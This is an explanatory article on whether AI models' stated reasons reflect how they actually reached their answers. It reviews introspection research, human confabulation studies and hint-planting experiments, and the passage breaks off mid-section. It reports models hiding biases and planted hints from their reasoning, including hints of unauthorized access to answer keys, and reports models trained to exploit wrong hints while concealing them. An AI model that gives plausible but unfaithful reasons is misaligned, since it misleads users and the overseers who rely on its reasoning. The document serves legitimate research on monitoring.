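# Asking AI models to explain themselves: what self-explanations can and cannot establish

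## What it means to ask a model for its reasons

A self-explanation is text in which an AI model states why it gave, or is giving, an output. A chatbot user can get one by typing "why?" after an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reach their answers through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody can read directly, so some people have proposed asking the model instead. The worry is that a model trained on human writing can produce a sensible reason for almost anything, whether or not that reason led to the answer.

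In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, act as a loan officer and write out its reasoning before each decision. One applicant had an income of $197,930 and a credit score of 743, and wanted $73,937 for a holiday. A second language model had prepared two versions of this application, one chatty and one formal. Gemma rejected the chatty version, saying that borrowing for a holiday was a "significant red flag" and suggested poor financial priorities. It approved the formal version, saying that the applicant's strong finances outweighed that concern. Neither piece of reasoning, as reported, mentions the writing style.

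One pair like this is weak evidence, because a model's output usually varies partly by chance and the rewriting changed more than tone (the formal version mentions the applicant's family, while the chatty one mentions having some great times). The pattern across 1,490 applications is stronger evidence. The formal versions had an approval rate 4.4 percentage points higher, though other changes in the rewriting may have contributed to the difference. The model cited tone as a reason in only 2.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

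A rejected applicant would want to know why, and may have a right to know in the European Union. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognized such a right in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case in which an Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The explanation has to let the person understand and challenge the decision. An applicant who is told that the holiday led to the rejection, when the phrasing did, will challenge the wrong thing.

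### Why nobody can simply look

A programmer who writes a loan-scoring rule by hand can point to the line that caused a rejection, but a deep network has no such line. It computes its output in many stages, using numbers called weights that are set by training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. This is why people commonly call deep networks "black boxes". *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) calls that name a misnomer, because anyone who has the code and the weights can inspect every step. The steps are hard to interpret, however. A single unit of the network, a "neuron", often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so a complete printout of the computation would contain no reasons that a person could recognise.

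Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is an activation. Within each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier positions, so that at the word "it" the network can fetch whatever "it" refers to. A second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the list instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some rescaling steps,

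$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the activations once attention has added its share. From the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is a forward pass, and each pass yields one token.

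A model may produce a one-word answer such as "reject" in one or two forward passes. Asking "why?" afterwards triggers new passes, which can use the text of the conversation and, through attention, the activations at earlier positions, where the model formed its decision. Whether models use those activations when they explain themselves is an empirical question.

### Where the proposal came from

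Programs that explain their decisions are older than deep learning. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s, had an explanation system, and Barez and colleagues see self-explaining language models as a continuation of that work. They also note that a rule-based program could display the rule it had executed, which a neural network cannot do because it has no such rule.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first deep network to justify image labels in sentences. A classifier assigned each bird photograph to one of 200 species. A sentence generator then took the image features and the chosen label and wrote, for example, that the bird was a Western Grebe because it had a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. Training rewarded the generator for matching people's descriptions of the photographs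 and for writing sentences from which a separate program could identify the species. Training never compared the sentence with the computation inside the classifier. The sentence mentioned the red eye because it was visible and typical of grebes, but the classifier may have relied on the beak.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection explanations, which report how a network determined its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification explanations, which show how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They built a system that produces justifications because these are more useful to people without technical training. The distinction also applies to chatbots. A user who asks a chatbot why it rejected a loan is asking for introspection but may well get a justification.

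Elton argued for "self-explaining AI" as a general programme. In Elton's view, deep networks would become more inscrutable, and simple, readable models would not replace them. But the human brain is also a black box, and people still trust one another, partly because they can explain their decisions in terms that make sense to others. For that trust, Elton added, the listener must believe that the speaker is not being deceptive and that the explanation maps onto the brain processes that produced the decision. A trustworthy self-explaining system would therefore need some measure of how the explanation relates to the decision, an estimate of uncertainty for both, and a warning when an input lies outside the range the system can handle.

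The relatedness measure came out of a complaint about networks that judge lung nodules. These networks output a cancer diagnosis along with scores for visual attributes such as texture and sphericity, and their designers presented the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objected that nobody had shown the two outputs to be connected, and proposed to calculate, for a diagnosis $D$ and an attribute $A_j$,

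$$R(A_j) = \sum_i \mathrm{MI}(L_i, D)\,\mathrm{MI}(L_i, A_j).$$

Here $L_i$ is the $i$-th number in the layer where the network splits into two branches, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high when the same internal numbers carry information about both the attribute and the diagnosis. A high score is not enough to meet Elton's own condition for trust. Spiky nodules are more often cancerous, so a number that is correlated with cancer for any reason will also carry information about spikiness, and the score can be high even if the network didn't use spikiness in its diagnosis.

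Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a looser version of the comparison with people in an interview on 30 May 2024. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) provides an automatic transcript. Altman had just conceded that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the problem of understanding what happens inside these models. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, asked whether that was an argument against releasing more powerful ones. Altman answered that nobody understands a human brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but that people can evidently follow some rules, and that anyone can ask them for the reasons behind their opinions. He added that there were other ways to understand a system and that the behaviour of these systems was very well characterised.

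As stated, this is an argument about releasing products. It includes neither the claim that a model's stated reasons would be true nor Elton's condition. Later in the same interview, Altman called it a mistake to assume that the systems think like humans. That is in some tension with the analogy, though whether the comparison with people holds depends on evidence about people as well as models.

By 2026 researchers were calling the proposal "introspective interpretability". Its main practical attraction is accessibility. Barez and colleagues point out that users need only ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat window, without special tools or a view of the model's internals. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, contrast this with the alternatives, which either take too much computation for the largest models or give results that only specialists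 can read.

### What form the reasons take

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example of a customer review: "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful." Suppose a model predicts from this review that the customer will buy. Its explanation could take several forms.

- Free text after the answer, known as a post-hoc explanation. The user asks why, and the model replies that the customer seemed pleased with the product despite its price.
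- A chain of thought, written before the answer. "Expensive" is negative, "high quality" and "very useful" are positive, the positives outweigh the negative, so the prediction is a purchase.
- A list of the words that mattered: "expensive", "high quality", "very useful".
- A small edit that would have flipped the answer, known as a counterfactual. Had the review read "expensive and not very useful", the model would have predicted no purchase.

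A chain of thought is already in the text when the model produces its answer, so unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be one of the causes of that answer. It can still leave out other causes. Gemma wrote its reasoning about the holiday loan before it decided, but its reasoning still left out the tone.

Word lists and edits are easier to check than free text. Anyone can run the model again on the edited review, and if it still predicts a purchase, the explanation was wrong, however sensible it looked. A free-text explanation like "The customer seemed pleased" is much harder to disprove because it fits almost anything the model might do with other reviews.

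### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked their field to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Agarwal and colleagues applied this distinction to language models' self-explanations in 2024 and described a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that most studies measure plausibility by collecting people's ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with one written by a person.

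Faithfulness is harder to measure, partly because "the process" is so vague. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines it narrowly enough to test, as the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were. The explanation of the holiday loan fails under this definition because tone was influential and the explanation leaves it out. The definition is narrow enough, though, that an explanation could name all the right concepts, get their roles wrong, and still pass.

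An explanation can be both convincing and faithful. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model labels "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and names "boring" as the word responsible, which most readers would find convincing. If replacing "boring" with "great" turns the label positive, and changing "movie" to "film" does nothing, then "boring" did affect the label and the explanation is faithful, though it may be incomplete.

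Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with an imagined model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin level. A physician finds this reassuring and accepts the prediction, which was actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit. Arcuschin and colleagues report a similar case with a real model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the text described the applicant as Caucasian, the model called the income implausibly high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When the text said African American, it called the same income strong and approved the loan. A careful loan officer might give either reason. Across 1,490 applications, a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by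 6 percentage points, but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending takes the attached reasons to be the model's own.

Faithful explanations can also be implausible. A student who asks a model for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the model had memorised the answer, the faithful explanation would be "I had it memorised", which would teach the student nothing. But an implausible explanation can be useful, as an example from Elton shows. Radiologists find the L1 vertebra by scanning down to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the one below it. Networks that Elton's group had trained for the task were brittle, and Elton guessed that they might be doing something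 like picking the bright object just above the kidneys. A radiologist who heard that explanation would find the method strange and would be right to trust the network less.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust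 the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a model can reach the same answer in several ways. The vertebra network can label L1 by using the kidneys, and a model can output 120 from memory and then write out a correct multiplication. Checking that multiplication doesn't reveal how the model got 120. Barez and colleagues give this kind of rationalising, where a model justifies an answer it had memorised, as an example of a reply that is both helpful and unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation. If a model computes 5! by adding the numbers from 1 to 5, answers 15 and says that it added them, its explanation is accurate, and the student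 can see where it went wrong.

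## Arguments from how models and minds work

Some critics of self-explanations argue that experiments are irrelevant because a language model has no means of knowing how it reached an answer. Sarkar (2024) sets out this argument in full in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Suppose a model produces an output $O$, such as "reject", and the user asks for an explanation $E$.

1. Writing $E$ is simply another run of the model, which predicts one token after another until it has a text that answers the request.
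2. This new run has no access to information about how the model computed $O$, such as the training data, weights or activations involved.
3. A text cannot reflect information that was unavailable to the process that wrote it. So $E$ cannot reflect the computation behind $O$.

Sarkar argues that asking for an answer and an explanation together doesn't help. If a user types "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer", the request for an explanation may change the answer and make the whole reply more coherent, but the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism that produces the reply.

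Sarkar calls a chatbot's explanations of its output "exoplanations", because they are exogenous to that output, and would like chat interfaces to label them as such. Sarkar contrasts them with "mechanismal explanations", which draw on facts about the mechanism itself, such as those produced by LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Sarkar avoids even the word "rationalisation" for what a chatbot writes, because it suggests more self-reflection than takes place.

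The argument establishes less than its title suggests, even if every step is right. Sarkar allows that an exoplanation may be correct. A model trained on many texts about lending could correctly guess that a low credit score led to a rejection. That guess would also count as faithful under Matton's definition, which doesn't depend on where an explanation came from. So the argument would show that a faithful self-explanation is an informed guess, which an outsider could also have made.

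The second step is the one that needs support, but Sarkar introduces it with an "if" and gives no separate argument for it. It has still been influential. In 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues used it as the first of their three reasons for doubting that self-explanations are faithful, though they concluded only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

### What a model can reach of its earlier computation

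Whether the second step holds depends on how attention works. At each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers from the activation at each token. In the description given in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query represents the information to look for, the key represents the information on offer, and the value is the content to pass on. For the token at position $t$, attention compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every position $s$ up to $t$, and mixes the values $v_s$ according to how well they match:

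$$\mathrm{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, this is why software can compute them once, store them in what engineers call the KV cache, and reuse them for every later token. If the software deletes the cache, the same model can compute the same keys and values again from the same text, apart from rounding.

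In the case of the rejected loan, the model picked "reject" on the basis of its activations at the position just before that word. When the applicant asks why, the keys and values from that position are still in the cache at every layer, and each token of the explanation can draw on them. So the second step is false for activations. It is true for the training data, because nothing in the cache records which documents shaped the weights, and roughly true for the weights, since the new run uses them but has no list of them to read.

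In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cache carries useful information in practice. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model whose internals anyone can alter. To get an activation pattern for a concept such as "love", they compared the model's activations when it was asked to talk about love with its activations when it was asked to talk about anything. They added this pattern to the middle layers while the model processed a first exchange whose wording was fixed in advance. Then they removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The visible text contained no clue, so any effect had to come through the cache.

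With a plain question, an injection barely changed the average probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the average was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Some of that increase may come from the injection disturbing the model's answers in general. Answers to plain factual questions hardly moved, but answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, they shifted more than the answers about injection did. A general disturbance does not as easily explain why the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, a readout from one of the last layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but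 it never identified "cats" or "bread".

The ability is fragile. On Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. But one working case is enough to refute Sarkar's claim that it is "theoretically impossible" for an explanation to reflect such information.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to an ordinary request for reasons. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. It could have decided this by working out what it would have said or by consulting the prediction it had made at the time. To distinguish between these, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" at the earlier sentence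 without changing the text. Claude then accepted the word as its own more often. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared had no similar effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier activations.

Claude's report that it had intended the word "bread" reflected its internal state, which Lindsey had altered, but Claude then invented a reason why the word had come to mind. A single self-explanation can evidently mix accurate and invented claims, and Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm" in these models.

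A model can also predict its own answer by simulating it, without using the stored traces. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of being asked whether you would answer yes or no to the question "Was Lincoln the 14th president?" You can work this out by considering whether Lincoln was the 14th president, without examining your beliefs. A model can do the same, and since it uses the same weights, it will usually predict itself correctly. But this shows only what the model would answer, not why. To discover that tone had affected its decision, Gemma would also have had to simulate its decision on the formal version of the application and compare the two.

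The same essay gives several reasons why access alone proves little. Attention passes on weighted averages, which can blur what happened at individual positions. Each layer has access only to the same layer's record of earlier tokens. The early layers of the new run therefore can't use what the late layers computed before, and the late layers have little computation left in which to use it. The record also omits the final probabilities.

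Training also does not reward models for accurately describing their own computation. In the first and longest stage, models learn to predict text that others wrote, and knowledge of people helps with this more than self-knowledge does. Later stages reward replies that users like and solutions that a program can verify. Models might still develop the ability to describe their own computation as a by-product (the essay grants that noticing odd combinations of concepts could help with hard problems), but it would be a mistake to assume that they have.

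### People who are asked for their reasons

Altman and Elton both compared models with people who explain themselves. The classic evidence on how well people do this comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and virtually all denied that it had played a part when the interviewer raised it.

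In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things in response to prompts. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that this was probably true. But for some words, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the cue could have influenced, so these reports weren't good evidence of awareness.

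Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Someone asked why they picked the stockings thinks of something that would plausibly make a person pick them, rather than recalling how they chose. In a third study that supports this, students read a scene from a novel, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than other people's guesses.

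On this theory, people are right about their reasons when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Gemma's loan decision fits the theory, since a holiday is a plausible reason for a rejection and a chatty style isn't.

Nisbett and Wilson list some weaknesses in their own evidence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A word pair may have been only one of several causes, so a student who named a different one could have been right. And people might do better if someone interrupted them mid-decision or trained them to pay attention to it. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes a more basic objection. It argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the psychological causes of their decision process, while the proper object of introspection is the process itself. This may defend introspection as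 philosophers understand it, but it is less help to a rejected applicant who wants to know what caused the decision.

In later experiments, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, so that people had to justify a choice they had not made. People often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons anyway, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, the reasons for swapped choices did not differ from the reasons for real ones in emotion, detail or confidence, and interviews afterwards suggested that people had not just been too polite to mention the swap.

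Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Participants tasted or smelled two products, picked one, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice. Before the second sampling, the experimenters had switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

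Claude's invented reason for "bread" looks like choice blindness, but there is a difference. Claude usually disowned the planted word until Lindsey tampered with its earlier activations. The people in these studies accepted the wrong face or jam with their memories untouched. (This doesn't make Claude the better introspector, since an unrelated word is easy to recognise as out of place.)

Some people conclude that we should tolerate unreliable self-explanations from AI models, since human self-reports are also unreliable and nobody proposes to stop asking for them. Even the *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) calls self-reports about choice indispensable to the humanities and social sciences. Sarkar similarly concedes that people's explanations of themselves meet the needs of everyday life, though they rarely mention neurons or low-level psychology. By this standard, it would be unfair to demand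 that a chatbot describe its own circuits.

The other lesson is that human self-report is a poor standard to copy. Models learn to explain themselves largely from text in which people explain themselves, and if Nisbett and Wilson are right, much of that text contains plausible theories rather than observations. There is also reason to expect models to do worse than people when they rely on such theories. People's theories about human behavior are often correct because they come from long experience with people, but a language model that applies them to itself is applying them to a different kind of system. For example, a theory of how loan officers think does not help predict how a chatty sentence will affect Gemma's activations. This second lesson seems the stronger one for anyone who wants to use self-explanations to learn about a model, since the first mainly shows that explanations can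 be useful for other things.

### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a model to count as introspecting. One is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on the model's internal states for something the input alone could not supply. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but others have to judge from your face or your words. For a language model, the paper requires that the model can recover a fact because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

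Aoki and colleagues also give an example that fails this test. Temperature is a setting that controls how readily the software picks unlikely tokens. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then found that the model was judging by the style of the text. If the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. A different model that saw the same text identified the temperature just as well.

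Singh and colleagues add the condition that the report must come from second-order computation, which uses a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They point out that every computation in a language model uses its hidden states. When a model labels a film review as negative, it computes the label from its activations, but nobody would call that introspection.

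Singh and colleagues compare transformers to reflective computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Transformers certainly use their internal values, and the researchers ask whether they also do anything like this kind of reflection.

Accurate reports can't settle whether a model represents its own states as states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond a certain size might detect tampering very reliably, and through a direct causal path, without representing its own states in this way. Singh and colleagues would also look for evidence that the internal signal covers other kinds of abnormality, that the model uses it for something else, such as hedging its answers, and that it tracks the tampering itself and not just the size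 of the activations. They admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They re-examined two kinds of published experiment and concluded that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection in this strong sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that their model introspects in this sense.

But a user may not need introspection. If the size-detecting rule is always right, the report it produces is faithful, whether or not it counts as introspection. Privileged access matters more in practice, because without it, a person could get the same explanation by showing the conversation to another model.

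Some philosophical accounts of human self-knowledge require less than Singh and colleagues do. Peter Carruthers argued in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use on other people. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), held that people work out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, much as in the Lincoln example. Singh and colleagues accept that language models could meet such standards more easily, and say they are criticizing claims of a dedicated capacity for self-inspection.

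If Carruthers is right, a model that rereads its own transcript and infers a reason is doing roughly what people do. That similarity doesn't make its explanation more informative, since an outside reader could draw the same inference. Byrne's method suits questions about what the model believes, but not questions about why it acted as it did. A model that is asked why it rejected a loan, and responds by considering what counts against the loan, will produce what Hendricks and colleagues called a justification. That justification could include the holiday, which counts against the loan whether or not it affected the decision.

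Argument alone can still rule out some self-explanations. If a user copies an answer into a new conversation without the original request, the model has no access to the activations that produced the answer and can only guess or simulate. A model that names the training document behind its answer is also guessing, unless it has an outside record. In an ordinary conversation, however, the architecture allows both a true report and a plausible invention, and experiments are needed to determine which a given model produces. Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests what to test. If models explain themselves from theories about plausible causes, they should fail most often when the real influence is something nobody would offer as a reason. Experimenters can test this by planting such an influence.

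## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

To judge a self-explanation, an experimenter has to know what the model relied on, which is usually uncertain. Experimenters can address this by planting an influence themselves. They ask the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they gave only some students the description of the messy crib.

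Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed a typical version of the procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, and record the model's answer and its chain of thought.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the hint.

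The result is the share of kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young calls this the faithfulness rate, but "disclosure rate" is more accurate, since the reasoning can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else.

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 questions with four options each. After reading the hint, the model repeats its first answer 62 times, switches to the hinted option 30 times, and switches to one of the other two options 8 times. In 12 of those 30 switches, the reasoning text acknowledges the hint, so the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%.

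The 8 stray switches come to about 4 for each unhinted option, so about 4 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The model had no influence to disclose in those cases. Excluding those 4 switches gives 12/26, or 46%. Young's procedure doesn't include this correction, though Young set the temperature to 0, which reduces chance variation.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

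Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on difficult reasoning tasks and had both models write a chain of thought before answering. In one condition, the researchers reordered the options in the prompt's solved examples so that the correct one always came first. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that the explanations never mentioned the reordering. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this, because people don't justify an answer about sport or medicine by saying that the first option was correct in all the earlier questions.

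Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought by default and use them to solve harder problems. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another was an answer in fake metadata attached to the question. A more troubling one was a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, followed by the answer, which the model could choose whether to use.

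On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Claude had used it, and R1's in 39%. For the unauthorized-access type, Claude's rate was higher, at 41% to R1's 19%. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates of 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 across all the potentially harmful prompts, so Claude must have mentioned some of the other harmful hints much less often than the unauthorized-access one.

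The reasoning texts that left out the hint were substantially longer, on average, than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity probably doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues then tried to raise the rates with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs and receives rewards for good ones. They rewarded an earlier version of Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would also disclose more in it. Disclosure did rise at first, by 63% on one test and 41% on another relative to where it started. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (Rewarding a model for naming hints is a different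 kind of training.)

In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model has to say which of four things increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish. The reward depended only on the final letter, so nothing in the training favoured an honest account of how the model chose it. The experiment shows that models trained with such rewards can leave the hint out of their reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in models that people actually use.

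### Newer models

Some developers have suggested that hint tests lose their signal as models improve, but models released since then still follow hints. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each kind of hint went into 5,976 runs. Five kinds were text that a judge could look for in the reasoning, and together they produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. These are Young's results by kind of hint:

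| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Reasoning discloses the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

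Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases, far above the rates in Anthropic's study. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Disclosure was lowest for the two hints that apply social pressure, one by appealing to an expert and the other to the model's own past answer, although Young had expected it to be lowest for the subtler hints.

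Young also tested R1 and got 74.8%, where Chen and colleagues had got 39%. Young offers three likely reasons for the difference. The new hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The higher rates therefore don't show that models became two or three times as open within a year. The wording of the hints alone could matter a lot. Anthropic's unauthorized-access hint let the model decide whether to use the information, whereas Young's told the model to use it.

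The scoring method matters just as much. Young also scored the same texts by searching for phrases such as "professor said" and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave a disclosure rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint from the Claude judge. The reasoning probably almost always mentioned the professor but often did not credit the professor with the answer. A model might write that an expert favours C, state that it will work the problem out independently, and then produce an argument for C. A reader of that text would know that the model had seen the expert's opinion but would underestimate its effect. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the definition used, and that choice changes the result for this hint by more than 40 percentage points.

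Most users never read the chain of thought, only the answer that follows it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for words connected with it. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The gap was extreme for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose reasoning contained the words in 93% of cases while none of its 819 answers did.

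These figures are rough because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by coincidence, especially in long reasoning texts. The share of cases with no real acknowledgment anywhere may be higher than 11.8%. But coincidence can't easily explain the 819 answers with no acknowledgment. Someone who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would apparently never learn about the hint, even though the model had usually mentioned it in its reasoning.

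Researchers have also planted hints in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought that told it to leave out something a reader would expect, such as Einstein. Some sentences gave a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name) and others an extreme one (hatred of humans). As the title indicates, models acted on these sentences without disclosing them. This is closer to an ordinary request for reasons, because the model must explain an answer whose cause is in its own earlier text.

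### Hints that take work to use

All the hints so far give the answer directly. A model can copy a letter in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. Chen and colleagues suspected that a model might have to mention its real reasons on tasks that it could solve only by writing out the steps. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested a version of this idea on 11 recent models, repeating a study that Emmons and colleagues had done only with Google's Gemini models. They used coded hints as well as simple ones. One coded hint gave the letters the values A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and so on, and defined the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

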